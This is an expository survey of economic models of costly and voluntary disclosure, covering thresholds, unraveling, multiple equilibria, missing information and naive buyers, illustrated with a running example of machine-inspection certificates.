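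### Verrecchia's manager and investors

Verrecchia's 1983 model applied the problem to the stock market. Grossman and Milgrom's theorem implied that managers would publish whatever they knew, but accounting research suggested that they used discretion, at least over timing. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, connects the model to studies from the 1970s and early 1980s that documented delays in reporting accounting numbers. If disclosure does less harm as time passes, the cost and the threshold both fall, and managers release news they had held back. Zhu adds that managers may also delay bad news in the hope that good news will offset it.

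The manager in the model sees a noisy signal of the company's value and decides whether to publish it. Publishing reduces that value by a proprietary cost c, whatever the signal is.

Investors dislike risk, and the price they pay is

P = E[u | information] − β(var[u | information]),

where u is the company's eventual value, var is the variance (a measure of uncertainty), and β is a deduction that never falls as uncertainty rises. Before hearing from the manager, investors think that u follows a normal distribution.

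Let s be the manager's best estimate of u, and let V be the uncertainty that remains even when investors know s. If the manager discloses, the shares sell for s − c − β(V). If the manager is silent, investors face the uncertainty V and also do not know which of the scores below τ the manager has. The indifference condition becomes

δ(τ) + β(V + var[s | s < τ]) − β(V) = c.

One term is again the threshold gap, and the other two are the extra discount that investors demand when they have to guess. This discount makes silence worse for the manager than it would be if investors did not mind risk, so the threshold is lower.

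Suppose buyers in the machine market deduct half a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for risk from what they would otherwise pay for an uncertified machine. With a fee of 10, the threshold drops from 20 to about 15.5. Uncertified machines are then worth about 7.8 on average, buyers deduct about 2.2, and the non-disclosure price is about 5.5. An owner at the threshold also keeps about 5.5 after paying for a certificate.

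Verrecchia proved that exactly one threshold exists for every positive cost. The left-hand side of the condition is close to zero when τ is very low, always rises with τ, and eventually exceeds any number, so it equals c exactly once. As c approaches zero, the threshold falls without limit, and when c is zero the manager discloses everything, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. Because a normal distribution has no highest value, some news is always good enough to justify disclosure, however high the fixed cost.

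In the 2001 survey, Verrecchia restated the argument with uniformly distributed news and risk-neutral investors. A firm produces a quantity x now and sells it next period at a price that depends on demand. Suppose the price is 24 + Y − x, where Y is the firm's private news about demand and is uniformly distributed between −12 and 12. The firm maximizes revenue by producing (24 + Y)/2, which brings in (24 + Y)²/4, or 36 with the worst news and 324 with the best.

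If disclosure costs 60, the threshold is Y = 0. A firm with that news will earn 144 before the fee, so investors would value it at 84 if it disclosed. Firms with worse news will earn 84 on average, so investors also value a silent firm at 84. Half of firms therefore disclose.

The early accounting models assume that managers will sacrifice company value to raise the current share price. It is not obvious why they would, and Verrecchia's survey calls this assumption the "thorniest problem" with the models. Some managers do have reasons to care about today's price. The company may be about to issue shares or use them to buy another business, and a manager who expects to leave has little interest in a reward that depends on the company's value years later. The machine's owner is an easier case because they are selling the machine now and will have no further stake in it.

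### Skeptical buyers and hidden scores

Buyers still treat silence as bad news when disclosure costs 10. They pay 10 for an uncertified machine, although the average machine is worth 50. But silence can now mean either that the news is bad or that it is good but not good enough to justify the cost, as Zhu describes for Verrecchia's traders. Half of the silent owners have machines worth more than the price of 10 and half have machines worth less, and buyers can't tell which are which.

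Buyers' skepticism still pushes owners to disclose, as the cascade from 60 down to 20 shows. Below 20, buyers could get an owner to disclose only by offering less than the average value of the uncertified machines, and competition prevents that. For example, the owner of a machine scoring 15 would certify only if buyers offered no more than 5 for uncertified machines, but a rival could then offer 6 and expect a profit.

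How skeptical buyers should be depends on the fee. A buyer who wrongly believed certificates were free would conclude that every uncertified machine was worthless and would pass up machines worth 10 on average.

Verrecchia's survey stresses that managers withhold information even though investors have rational expectations about what it contains. Hidden scores alone are therefore not evidence that buyers are naive. That evidence would have to come from prices, because naive buyers would pay more for uncertified machines than those machines are worth on average.

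## How the size of the fee moves the threshold

At a fee of 10, the owner of a machine that scored 20 is indifferent between certifying it and staying silent. In equilibrium, the threshold gap, δ(τ) = τ − E[s | s < τ], equals the fee, so it determines how far the threshold moves when the inspector charges 11 instead. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, derive the same condition for a market in which used-car owners can pay c for a credible appraisal. They call δ the "mean-advantage-over-inferiors function".

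### Why the threshold moves further than the fee

In the standard example δ(τ) = τ/2, so each extra point on the fee raises the threshold by two points. Only one of them comes directly from the fee. If the fee rose from 10 to 11 and buyers kept paying 10 for an uncertified machine, the threshold would move from 20 to 21. But the machines that owners stop certifying, with scores between 20 and 21, are better than those that were already uncertified. They raise the average score of uncertified machines to 10.5, so buyers pay 10.5 and the threshold moves to 21.5. Owners of even better machines then stop certifying, which raises the price to 10.75, and so on. The increases in the threshold add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

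For any smooth distribution, differentiating δ(τ) = c gives δ′(τ) × dτ/dc = 1, or

dτ/dc = 1/δ′(τ).

The slope δ′(τ) is 1 − m, where m is the rate at which the silent average rises with the threshold (one half in the example). Raising the threshold can only add machines to the silent group that are better than those already in it. This cannot lower the average, so m is never negative and δ′ is never above 1. Wherever δ is rising, the threshold therefore moves by at least as much as the fee does, and by more if any owners have scores right around the threshold.

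The rate m has a simple form. Write F(τ) for the share of owners with scores below τ and f(τ) for the density of owners at τ. Each newly silent machine beats the silent average by δ(τ), and f(τ)/F(τ) measures how numerous the newcomers are relative to the owners already silent, so m = δ(τ)f(τ)/F(τ). In equilibrium the gap equals the fee, which gives

dτ/dc = 1/(1 − c f(τ)/F(τ)).

In the standard example with a fee of 10, the density of scores at the threshold, f, is 0.01 and the share of owners below it, F, is 0.2. The fraction c f/F is therefore 0.5, and the threshold rises at a rate of two points for each one-point increase in the fee. The threshold moves most when many owners are at it and few are below it.

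### When good machines are common

The family of distributions F(s) = s^k on scores from 0 to 1 makes the role of the distribution easy to see. An even spread has k = 1. A higher k means more good machines, and if k is a whole number, s^k is the distribution of the best of k independent, evenly spread scores. The average score below τ is

(1/τ^k) ∫₀^τ s · k s^(k−1) ds = kτ/(k + 1),

so the gap is τ/(k + 1) and

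τ = (k + 1)c,

as long as this is below 1. At higher fees nobody certifies. The table gives results for several values of k, with scores and fees multiplied by 100 to match the machine market.

| k | Average score | Threshold, fee of 10 | Silent, fee of 10 | Threshold, fee of 11 | Silent, fee of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33 | 15 | 39% | 16.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 20% | 22 | 22% |
| 2 | 67 | 30 | 9% | 33 | 11% |
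| 4 | 80 | 50 | 6% | 55 | 9% |
| 8 | 89 | 90 | 43% | 99 | 92% |

The threshold rises steadily with k. When most machines are good, most of those below any threshold have scores just beneath it, so an owner at the threshold loses little by being averaged with them. The share of silent owners falls at first, because fewer machines have low scores, and then rises as the threshold reaches the scores that most machines have. With k = 8, raising the fee by one point more than doubles the number of silent owners, while with evenly spread scores it adds only two owners in every hundred.

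### Why there is normally one threshold

If δ rises over the whole range of scores, it can equal the fee only once. Economists usually guarantee this by assuming a log-concave density, one whose logarithm is concave. Equivalently, for any fixed step h, the ratio f(s + h)/f(s) never rises as s increases. Once such a density starts to fall, it never rises again. The uniform, normal and exponential densities are all log-concave.

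The link to the threshold gap takes two steps. First, integration by parts turns the gap into

δ(τ) = G(τ)/F(τ),

where G(τ) is the area under F up to τ. Since F is the derivative of G, the gap is G/G′. Its inverse, G′/G, is the slope of log G, so the gap never falls if log G is concave. Second, Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that log-concavity passes from a function to its integral: if f has it, so does F, and if F has it, so does G.

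A log-concave density is therefore sufficient for the result but not necessary. The lognormal density is not log-concave, and neither is the density of F(s) = s^k when k is below 1, but F is log-concave in both cases, so the gap still rises. Truncating a distribution also preserves log-concavity, so a log-concave distribution of scores would stay log-concave if every machine that scored under 30 were scrapped.

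Bertomeu and colleagues object in *Random Disclosure Costs* that the assumption has no economic basis and that theorists make it for mathematical convenience. It can easily fail when a market mixes different kinds of seller, because the combined density may have two peaks. If the gap dips anywhere on its way up from zero, it takes some values more than once, so some fees have several equilibria.

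### A fee that silences nobody

Log-concavity prevents the gap from crossing the fee more than once, but it does not ensure that they meet at all. Bertomeu and colleagues illustrate this with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Scores in this example can be negative, as a company's value might be after large losses. Because the lower tail is exponential, the average score below any threshold up to zero is exactly 1 less than the threshold. The gap therefore stays at 1 for thresholds up to zero and rises for thresholds above zero.

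A tiny increase in the fee can take a market from full disclosure to disclosure by fewer than half of sellers. At a fee of 0.9, no threshold is possible and every seller discloses. Wherever buyers expected the silent group to end, the seller at its upper edge would lose at least 1 by staying silent but only 0.9 by disclosing. At a fee of exactly 1, every threshold up to zero is an equilibrium. At 1.01, the threshold is about 0.1, and only about 45 percent of sellers disclose.

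A fee just below 1 is about 70 percent of the standard deviation of scores in this market, so it is not small. If scores followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, about 39 percent of sellers would stay silent at that fee. The difference comes from the lower tail. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that a partial-disclosure equilibrium exists at every positive fee if the density in the lower tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as the normal density does.

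Scores in the Laplace market have no lower limit, so full disclosure there has the same technical weakness that Milgrom noticed when disclosure is free. This matters little in practice, because if scores stopped at −10, a fee of 0.9 would produce a threshold with fewer than one seller in a thousand below it.

### Three equilibria at the same fee

For the opposite problem, Bertomeu and colleagues combine two groups of sellers. A third of sellers belong to a low group with a median value of about 2.7, and the rest belong to a high group that bunches closely around 7.4. (The logarithms of the values follow normal distributions with means of 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1/3 and 1/10.) The fee is 3. Three non-disclosure prices satisfy the equilibrium condition, and the shares of sellers who disclose follow from the distribution:

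| Non-disclosure price | Threshold | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 5.9 | 66% |
| 3.7 | 6.7 | 57% |
| 5.8 | 8.8 | 3% |

A typical seller in the high group who discloses receives 7.4 and keeps 4.4 after the fee of 3. This seller discloses if buyers expect only the low group to stay silent, because buyers then pay a silent seller only 2.9. If buyers instead expect almost everyone to stay silent, they pay a silent seller 5.8, so the same seller doesn't disclose. In both cases, sellers behave as buyers expect.

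In the equilibrium with a price of 3.7, a higher fee leads to more disclosure. When the fee rises from 2.75 to 3, the threshold falls from about 7.0 to 6.7, and the share of sellers who disclose rises from about 47 to 57 percent. The threshold lies on the lower edge of the high group, where sellers are so densely packed that raising the threshold by 0.1 raises the silent average by about 0.17. The gap between them therefore narrows as the threshold rises, so the threshold must fall for the gap to match a higher fee. In the formula, m is above 1, and both δ′ and dτ/dc are negative.

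A market would be unlikely to stay at 3.7. If buyers offered slightly more for silent sellers, extra sellers would go silent and the average among silent sellers would rise by more than the offer had, so competing buyers would keep bidding until the price reached 5.8. If buyers offered slightly less, the price would fall to 2.9. The equilibria at 2.9 and 5.8 are stable after small disturbances, and in both of them a higher fee reduces disclosure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, that with a single seller the lowest and highest equilibrium thresholds never fall when the disclosure cost rises.

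These two equilibria can still produce sudden changes in disclosure. All three equilibria exist only for fees between about 2.5 and 3.1. If the market is in the one where most sellers disclose and the fee rises just above 3.1, that equilibrium disappears and disclosure drops from more than 60 percent to less than 2 percent.

### Choosing between equilibria

Ruling out the unstable equilibrium leaves two equilibria with very different amounts of disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues choose between them with a test called *neologism-proofness*, which Joseph Farrell devised in 1993 for games of cheap talk. A neologism is a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium being tested. The equilibrium fails if some sellers could send such a message with a suggested meaning that would be true if buyers believed it.

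Suppose that buyers in the two-group market pay 2.9 for silence, and a silent seller asks to be paid 5.8 instead, claiming to be one of the sellers who would stay silent at that price. If buyers agreed to such requests, all sellers with values under 8.8 would gain. Those already silent would get 5.8 instead of 2.9, and those with values between 5.9 and 8.8, who now disclose, would get 5.8 instead of their value minus the fee, which is less. Sellers above 8.8 do better by disclosing, so they would not make the claim. The sellers who make it are therefore exactly those with values under 8.8. Their average value is 5.8, because 5.8 is itself an equilibrium price, so buyers who believed the claim would pay the right amount.

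The same argument rules out any equilibrium when another has a higher non-disclosure price, so only the one with the highest price, which has the least disclosure, survives. The test therefore rules out full disclosure whenever a partial-disclosure equilibrium exists. It also restores the ordinary effect of the fee, since a higher fee never increases disclosure in the selected equilibrium. Disclosure can still change abruptly. In the two-group market, the share of sellers who disclose in the selected equilibrium falls from about two-thirds to about a fifth as the fee passes 2.5.

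Sellers have good reason to favor this choice. Each gets the larger of p₀ and s − c, so a higher p₀ helps some sellers and hurts none. In the earlier market where 96 percent of machines scored 100, even the owner of a perfect machine prefers the equilibrium in which nobody certifies. With a fee of 3, that owner gets 97.5 there, compared with 97 after paying for a certificate. Haghpanah and colleagues also think a seller and the market may be able to coordinate on the seller's preferred equilibrium. In their model, the testing firm guards against this by choosing a test that removes equilibria with little disclosure.

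The argument is weakest on the buyers' side. The test is whether the announcement would be true if buyers believed it, but their existing belief is just as accurate, and they lose nothing by keeping it. Believing the announcement is also risky if sellers do not all change their behavior together. If only the sellers who were already silent made the announcement, while those with values between 5.9 and 8.8 kept disclosing out of habit, buyers would pay 5.8 for things worth 2.9 on average.

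Buyers may also want the information. In the basic machine market, they break even whatever they learn. But Kartik and colleagues consider a decision maker who uses the evidence to choose an action. The equilibrium with the highest threshold is best for the seller but worst for this decision maker. Bertomeu and colleagues themselves leave the choice of equilibrium more open in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, where buyers read scores with error and a higher fee can increase disclosure. They argue there that investors' demand for information probably shapes disclosure in modern financial markets, which favors the equilibrium with more disclosure. Neologism-proofness is therefore most convincing when buyers care only about paying a fair price, because buyers who need the score for a decision have a reason to keep interpreting silence harshly.

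### A wider spread of scores

A fee of 10 keeps a smaller share of owners silent when machines differ more in value. In the standard example, a fifth of owners stay silent. If scores were spread evenly from 25 to 75, with the same average, the threshold would be 45 and two-fifths of owners would stay silent.

Bertomeu and colleagues give an argument that does not require scores to be evenly spread. Multiplying every score and the fee by the same number, such as 2, is like changing the currency. The threshold and the non-disclosure price double, and the same owners disclose. If the fee then returns to its original level while the scores stay doubled, at least as many owners disclose, provided that the market has only one equilibrium or always settles on the one with the highest non-disclosure price. So doubling the spread of scores at an unchanged fee cannot reduce disclosure. Doubling also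 raises the average score, but this does not affect who discloses, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

The effect of a fee depends on its size relative to the spread of scores. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a fee of 10 gives a threshold of about 27, and 13 percent of sellers stay silent. If the standard deviation is halved to 10, the same fee gives a threshold of about 55, and 68 percent stay silent.

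Verrecchia (1990), in *Information quality and discretionary disclosure*, applied this relationship to the quality of a manager's information. As Richardson (2001) summarizes the result in *Discretionary Disclosure: A Note*, the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. Precision affects the spread of scores because each score is an estimate. If an inspection revealed nothing, every machine would get the average score of 50 and no owner would pay to show it. More accurate inspections move scores further from the average, which makes a good score more valuable to show.

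Better information may stretch the distribution of scores unevenly, unlike doubling every score. Kartik and colleagues find that when the threshold is below the average score, greater precision is sure to increase disclosure only if it also moves scores toward the extremes strongly enough that those near the threshold become relatively rarer. Common families of distributions meet this condition. Among companies, the evidence on how uncertainty affects disclosure is mixed, according to Bertomeu and colleagues.

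### When other people also hold evidence

So far buyers have learned about a machine only from its owner. Kartik and colleagues study several senders trying to influence a decision maker who wants to know whether a statement is true. Each sender may have separate evidence and must pay to show it. Each wants the decision maker to think the statement more likely, or less likely, regardless of the truth. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosure is costly, more disclosure by one sender leads to less by the others.

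Suppose that a machine is either sound and worth 100 or faulty and worth nothing. The owner's evidence makes it 60 percent likely to be sound, and buyers who see no certificate put the chance at 40 percent. With a fee of 20, the owner is indifferent between certifying and staying silent, since 60 − 20 = 40. Now suppose the manufacturer has an even chance of publishing records that settle the matter. If the owner certifies, the expected price is still 60, which leaves 40 after the fee. If the owner stays silent, the price is 40 if the records do not appear and 60 on average if they do, because the owner thinks the machine is 60 percent likely to be sound. Staying silent is now worth 50 on average, so the owner stops certifying.

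When disclosure carries a fee, other evidence gives the seller at the threshold less reason to disclose. That seller thinks the machine is better than buyers infer from silence, and so expects other evidence to bring buyers closer to the seller's view, doing for free part of what the certificate would have done. Without a fee, the seller at the threshold and the buyers agree, so the seller doesn't expect other evidence to move buyers in either direction. Each sender's threshold is then the same as it would be with no other senders.

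Lowering one sender's fee lowers that sender's threshold and either raises the others' thresholds or leaves them unchanged, so the others may disclose less. Lowering the fee for everyone could raise or lower a given sender's threshold, because the lower fee encourages the sender to disclose but any extra disclosure by others discourages the sender from doing so.

The decision maker can even lose from a lower fee. In a numerical example, two senders with opposite interests each hold evidence that is either conclusive or suggestive, and the decision maker wants to minimize an estimate's squared error. At a fee of 0.36, each sender discloses only conclusive evidence in its own favor, and the expected error is 0.19. A single sender would also disclose favorable suggestive evidence, and the error would be 0.1864. Raising the fee to 0.38 with both senders present allows an equilibrium as accurate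 as with one sender. The differences are small, but they go against the common view that opposing advocates reveal more of the truth.

These results require the senders' evidence to be independent given the truth. Suppose instead that two sellers with the same interest might both hold the same inspection report, and that showing it costs nothing. Silence from both then looks worse than silence from one, and each seller discloses more than they would alone.

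## Why scores stay hidden even when disclosure is free

Even when the inspector certifies scores for free, full disclosure depends on the other premises of the proof, any of which can fail on its own. If owners could forge certificates, showing one would be cheap talk, and unraveling could not start until someone vouched for the evidence. If the evidence is sound but some owners have no score, or buyers read too little into silence, a threshold appears much like the one a fee produces. When owners do not all want to look better, when a certificate is itself a bad sign, or when one buyer dictates the price, all owners may stay silent, only those with mid-range scores may disclose, or the threshold may lie anywhere.

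### Owners who have no score

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the company. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further.

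Suppose one machine owner in five never had an inspection and cannot prove it. These machines are worth 50 on average, like the rest. If everyone is silent at first, buyers pay 50, and owners with scores above 50 certify. Out of every 100 owners, that leaves 20 with no score, whose machines average 50, and 40 with scores below 50, whose machines average 25. The price of an uncertified machine drops to 33.3. More owners certify, and the price drops to 30.95, then settles at 30.90. The 20 owners without a score can never leave the silent group, so their machines keep its average value from falling further.

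Because disclosure is free, the threshold equals the non-disclosure price:

τ = (20 × 50 + 0.8τ × τ/2) / (20 + 0.8τ).

This simplifies to τ² + 50τ = 2,500, so τ is about 30.9. Roughly 25 of the 100 owners have scores below that and hide among the 20 who have none. The owner of a machine that scored 5 sells it for 30.9. The owners without a score bear the cost, since they also get 30.9 for machines worth 50 on average.

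For any distribution, let λ be the share of owners without a score and μ the average score. The condition, which Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, take from Jung and Kwon, is then

λ(μ − τ) = (1 − λ)G(τ),

where G(τ) is again the area under F up to τ. It equals the average amount by which scores fall short of τ, counting scores above τ as no shortfall. The left side is what owners without a score lose, and the right side is what owners with low scores gain by hiding among them. In the example each side is about 3.8 per owner.

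As τ rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so there is exactly one threshold, even without log-concavity. It always lies below the average score. Neither result is guaranteed when there is a fee. Bertomeu and colleagues, who treat a missing score as an infinite fee, explain why there cannot be several equilibria here. If a second equilibrium had a higher price for sellers who stay silent, some sellers would gain and none would lose, as with a fee, so the average amount sellers keep would rise. But sellers here pay no fees, so that average is 50 in every equilibrium.

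In the standard example, the threshold is τ = 100√λ/(1 + √λ), where λ is the share of owners who lack a score. Because of the square root, even a few missing scores raise the threshold substantially. It is 9 if one owner in a hundred lacks a score, 18 if one in twenty does, and 41 if one in two does.

Buyers are still as skeptical as the facts allow. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that the equilibrium threshold gives the lowest non-disclosure price of any threshold. If owners hid only scores below 20, machines without a disclosed score would be worth 32.2 on average, and if they hid all scores below 50, the average would be 33.3. Adding a machine to this group lowers the average only if the machine is worth less than the average, so the average is lowest when the threshold equals it.

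When some owners have no score, doubling every score doubles the threshold, so the same owners disclose. Smith shows that with normally distributed values, the probability of disclosure in this case depends on neither the mean nor the variance. With a fixed fee, by contrast, a wider spread of scores brings more disclosure. When both frictions are present, the fee raises the threshold less than it would alone. If one owner in five has no score, a fee of 10 raises the threshold from 30.9 to 41.8, compared with a rise from 0 to 20 when everyone has a score.

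Smith thinks the explanation suits drug companies, because investors cannot predict when trial results will arrive. It is less convincing for earnings forecasts, because a company surely knows something about its own earnings. Sometimes buyers are unsure how much evidence a seller has. In an example from *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), investors do not know how long a fund has been trading, so its manager can present a shorter record with fewer low returns.

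### News, registers and penalties

An owner who hides a score may later want to show it, for example if buyers learn that no machine of that make scores above 50. The threshold for that make then halves from 30.9 to about 15.5, and silent owners with scores between the two now certify. Jung and Kwon noted that when a manager discloses information to show that matters are not as bad as investors feared, the disclosure also reveals that the manager had been withholding it.

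Unreliable outside news can make a disclosure threshold break down. In Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, investors see a report that may be real or fake, and in the basic model it can be real only if the manager is informed. If informed managers disclosed every value above 31 and a report put the value at 60, investors would treat the report as fake when the manager stayed silent, because a manager who knew the value was 60 would have published it. They would also think it more likely that the manager knew nothing, so they would pay more for the shares. A manager with a value just above 31 would therefore gain from silence, since investors would dismiss even an accurate report, but a manager with a value just below 31 would get no such benefit, so the threshold cannot last.

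The equilibrium has two thresholds. Informed managers always hide values below the lower one and always disclose values above the upper one. Between the two, they disclose with a probability that rises with the value. Both thresholds are higher than the single threshold that would apply without news, so managers disclose less when there is news, although investors also learn from the news itself.

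In the machine market, all scored owners would disclose if the inspector kept a public register of every machine inspected, without the scores, because they could no longer pass for owners without a score. The public spending that can restore full disclosure despite a fee would work here too, as Bertomeu and colleagues show, but owners without a score would have to spend 50 to receive 50.

Penalties for hiding a score can lead more owners to hide. In Dye (2015), *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, an investigator sometimes discovers after the sale that the seller withheld information. The seller then pays damages in proportion to the buyer's overpayment. Suppose the investigator catches half of those who hide scores, and damages equal the overpayment. An owner with a score of 20 who can sell for 31 by staying silent gains 11 and expects to pay back 5.5,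 so hiding is still worthwhile. At any given price, the penalty halves the gain from hiding but changes nobody's decision. But because buyers expect some compensation, they bid more for uncertified machines, which raises the threshold from 30.9 to 36.6.

Dye finds this perverse effect over a wide range of penalties. It disappears once expected damages exceed the overpayment, because hiding a score then loses money. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer that adds a second, lower cutoff. Below it, the harm to a seller's reputation outweighs the gain from silence, so sellers disclose both good and very bad news and hide anything in between.

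### Buyers who take silence at face value

*Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) describes a buyer who knows that disclosures are truthful but infers nothing from silence. This buyer offers 50 for an uncertified machine, so every owner whose machine scores below 50 stays silent even though certificates are free.

Real buyers may be only partly naive. As an illustration, let χ be the weight that the non-disclosure price gives to the overall average of 50, with the rest going to the true average of silent machines:

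p₀ = 50χ + (1 − χ)τ/2.

Since τ = p₀ + c, the threshold is

τ = 2(c + 50χ)/(1 + χ).

| Weight on the overall average, χ | Threshold, no fee | Threshold, fee of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 47 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 |

With free certificates, a weight of 0.25 leaves the same scores hidden as a fee of 10 does when buyers are fully skeptical. The machines with hidden scores average 10 in both cases, but fully skeptical buyers pay 10 for one, while partly naive buyers pay 20.

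Naivety also makes the threshold less sensitive to the fee. Each extra point on the fee raises the threshold by 2/(1 + χ) points instead of 2, because the price of a silent machine follows the quality of silent machines less closely. But the fee at which nobody certifies is still 50, because when every owner is silent, the average silent machine is the average machine and the naive estimate is correct.

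Missing scores can produce the same price and disclosure threshold as naive buyers. When one owner in five has no score, these owners make up about 45 percent of those who stay silent, so well-informed buyers give the overall average a weight of 0.45. The price and the threshold are then both 30.9, as they would be if every owner had a score and buyers were naive with χ = 0.45. The well-informed buyers would get machines worth the 30.9 they paid, on average, while the naive buyers would pay the same for machines worth half as much.

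The effect of χ depends on whether it describes a mistake that all buyers share or the proportion of buyers who are completely naive. If two or more completely naive buyers bid for each machine, they push the price of a machine with an undisclosed score to 50, however many skeptics there are. Skeptics can avoid overpaying by not buying, but that doesn't lower the price.

Buyers should become more skeptical about undisclosed quality with experience, since those who keep overpaying have a chance to notice, and insufficient skepticism appears in experiments where buyers get no repeated feedback. Ispano and Schwardmann (2023), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, study policies to protect insufficiently skeptical consumers. Mandatory disclosure, third-party disclosure and consumer education all work when there is a single seller, but with two competing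 sellers, each may increase exploitation and reduce welfare.

### Sellers who do not want the highest price

Some sellers do not want to look as good as possible. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, quote Warren Buffett as saying that Berkshire Hathaway wanted its shares to trade close to their true value and disliked overvaluation as much as undervaluation. They study senders who each want a particular response from the receiver, and the response a sender wants may depend on the truth.

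Unraveling can occur even if managers have only a mild wish to look better. If each manager wants a share price 5 above the company's true value and dislikes misses above and below that target equally, the manager with the best news in any silent group still gains by disclosing. All managers therefore disclose if investors know that every manager is informed.

The result changes if one manager in five has no information. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, investors pay 48 for a silent company, and informed managers hide only values between 38 and 48. A manager whose company is worth 45 wants a price of 50, so she stays silent and gets 48 rather than disclosing and getting 45. A manager whose company is worth 10 wants a price of 15, so she discloses because 10 is much closer to that than 48. This matches Hummel and colleagues' general finding that managers whose interests are close to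 investors' withhold moderately bad news and disclose extremely bad news. Managers who simply want the highest price withhold extremely bad news and disclose moderately bad news.

Unraveling can fail even when every seller has a score, if all sellers want to look average. A company might fear that good news would attract rivals and that bad news would alarm its bank. If everyone stays silent, outsiders estimate each score at 50, which is what every seller wants, so nobody gains by disclosing. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if outsiders would interpret silence in the way that is worst for the seller. Hummel and colleagues show that in such cases the seller always prefers the equilibria that reveal less, while outsiders prefer full disclosure.

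### When a certificate looks bad

In Harbaugh and To's model, sellers still want to look as good as possible, but buyers have some information of their own, and a pass-fail certificate replaces the exact score. In their main example, converted to the machine scale, the certificate proves only that a score is at least 40. Each buyer also has a hunch about the machine. The chance that the hunch is favorable equals the score, so it is 90 percent for a machine that scored 90.

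If nobody certifies, buyers with a favorable hunch estimate the score at 66.7 and the others at 33.3. An owner with score s therefore expects an estimate of

33.3 + s/3.

Suppose that buyers would assume a machine with an unexpected certificate had barely passed, and would value it at 40. The owner of a machine that scored 40 can expect 46.7 by staying silent, and the owner of one that scored 90 can expect 63.3. Both amounts are more than 40, so neither owner wants to certify, and everyone stays silent.

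Buyers can reasonably read the certificate harshly because owners of the weakest machines that pass have the least to lose by showing it. Owners of strong machines can rely on buyers' hunches instead. If buyers had no information of their own, all owners whose machines passed would gain equally from certifying, so buyers would have no reason to single out the weakest. They would value a certified machine at 70, the average of those that pass, and every owner who could certify would do so.

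Another possible outcome is *countersignaling*, in which the strongest sellers stay silent while weaker ones certify. If the chance of a favorable hunch rises with the cube of the score, there is an equilibrium in which owners with scores from 40 to 87 certify. Those above 87 stay silent, as do those who failed, and rely on buyers' hunches to tell them apart. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in these examples, and the market's outcome depends on how sellers behave at the start.

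Harbaugh and To compared how often economists with doctorates used titles such as "Dr." and "Professor" in 26 departments in one American state. In departments at doctoral universities, 6 of 128 economists used a title in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 in the other departments. On course syllabi, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. The pattern fits the theory, but the departments may simply have different customs.

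A harder or more finely graded test prevents this kind of modesty. In the main example, silence by everyone is no longer an equilibrium if the pass mark is above 50, because an owner who barely passes does better with a certificate even if buyers assume the lowest passing score. Adding a higher grade for scores of at least 60 also works. Owners who earn it disclose, which makes silence less attractive to owners between 40 and 60, so they disclose too. The inspector's original certificate gives the exact score, so buyers have nothing to be suspicious about.

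### A buyer who sets the price

Now suppose there is only one buyer, who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each owner would rather keep the machine than sell it for less than 40 percent of its score. An owner who certifies a score of 80 gets an offer of 32, which is no better than keeping the machine.

If every owner stays silent, the buyer's best offer is 40. An offer of P attracts owners with scores up to 2.5P, whose machines are worth 1.25P on average. The buyer's profit per machine and the number of sellers both rise with P until P reaches 40, when every owner sells. No owner can do better by certifying, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to stay silent.

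Almost any other outcome is also an equilibrium. Suppose owners with scores above 50 certify and the rest stay silent. The buyer offers the silent owners 20, and they accept. The owner of a machine that scored 80 would refuse 20, so he loses nothing by certifying. The same reasoning holds for any cut-off from 0 to 100, so the theory does not determine where the threshold is. If all owners stay silent, they gain 20 on average compared with keeping their machines, and the buyer's average profit is 10. With a cut-off of 50, owners gain 5 and the buyer makes 25. If all owners disclose, they gain nothing and the buyer makes 30.

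Ali and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for senders who can make any true statement, however vague. They compare disclosure with a benchmark in which the sender commits in advance to a test whose results go straight to the receiver. An equilibrium of the disclosure game can match, exactly or arbitrarily closely, any pair of average payoffs that such a test could produce. The theorem requires that the sender never benefits from proving everything, that each statement has a worst interpretation that nobody would want to invite, and that payoffs satisfy a continuity condition. The machine market with competing buyers violates the first requirement, because the owner of a perfect machine gains by proving that it is perfect.

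The proof begins by dividing the possible scores into groups. Each sender proves only which group their score belongs to, and the receiver assumes the worst about anyone who says anything else, so no sender gains by departing from the plan. Unlike a test, this plan cannot give the same score different results at random, because a sender who could choose between the results would always pick the better one. But when scores are finely spread, putting near-identical scores into different groups has almost the same effect as randomizing.

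In the leading application, the informed party is a customer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before a monopolist names a price. If customers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and production is free, the monopolist charges 50 when nobody can disclose anything, and customers gain 12.5 on average. With disclosure, they gain almost 25 on average in some equilibria and nothing in others. Giving the customer some bargaining power doesn't restore unraveling. If a coin toss decides who names the price, disclosure matters only when the monopolist names it, and full disclosure then leaves the customer with nothing.

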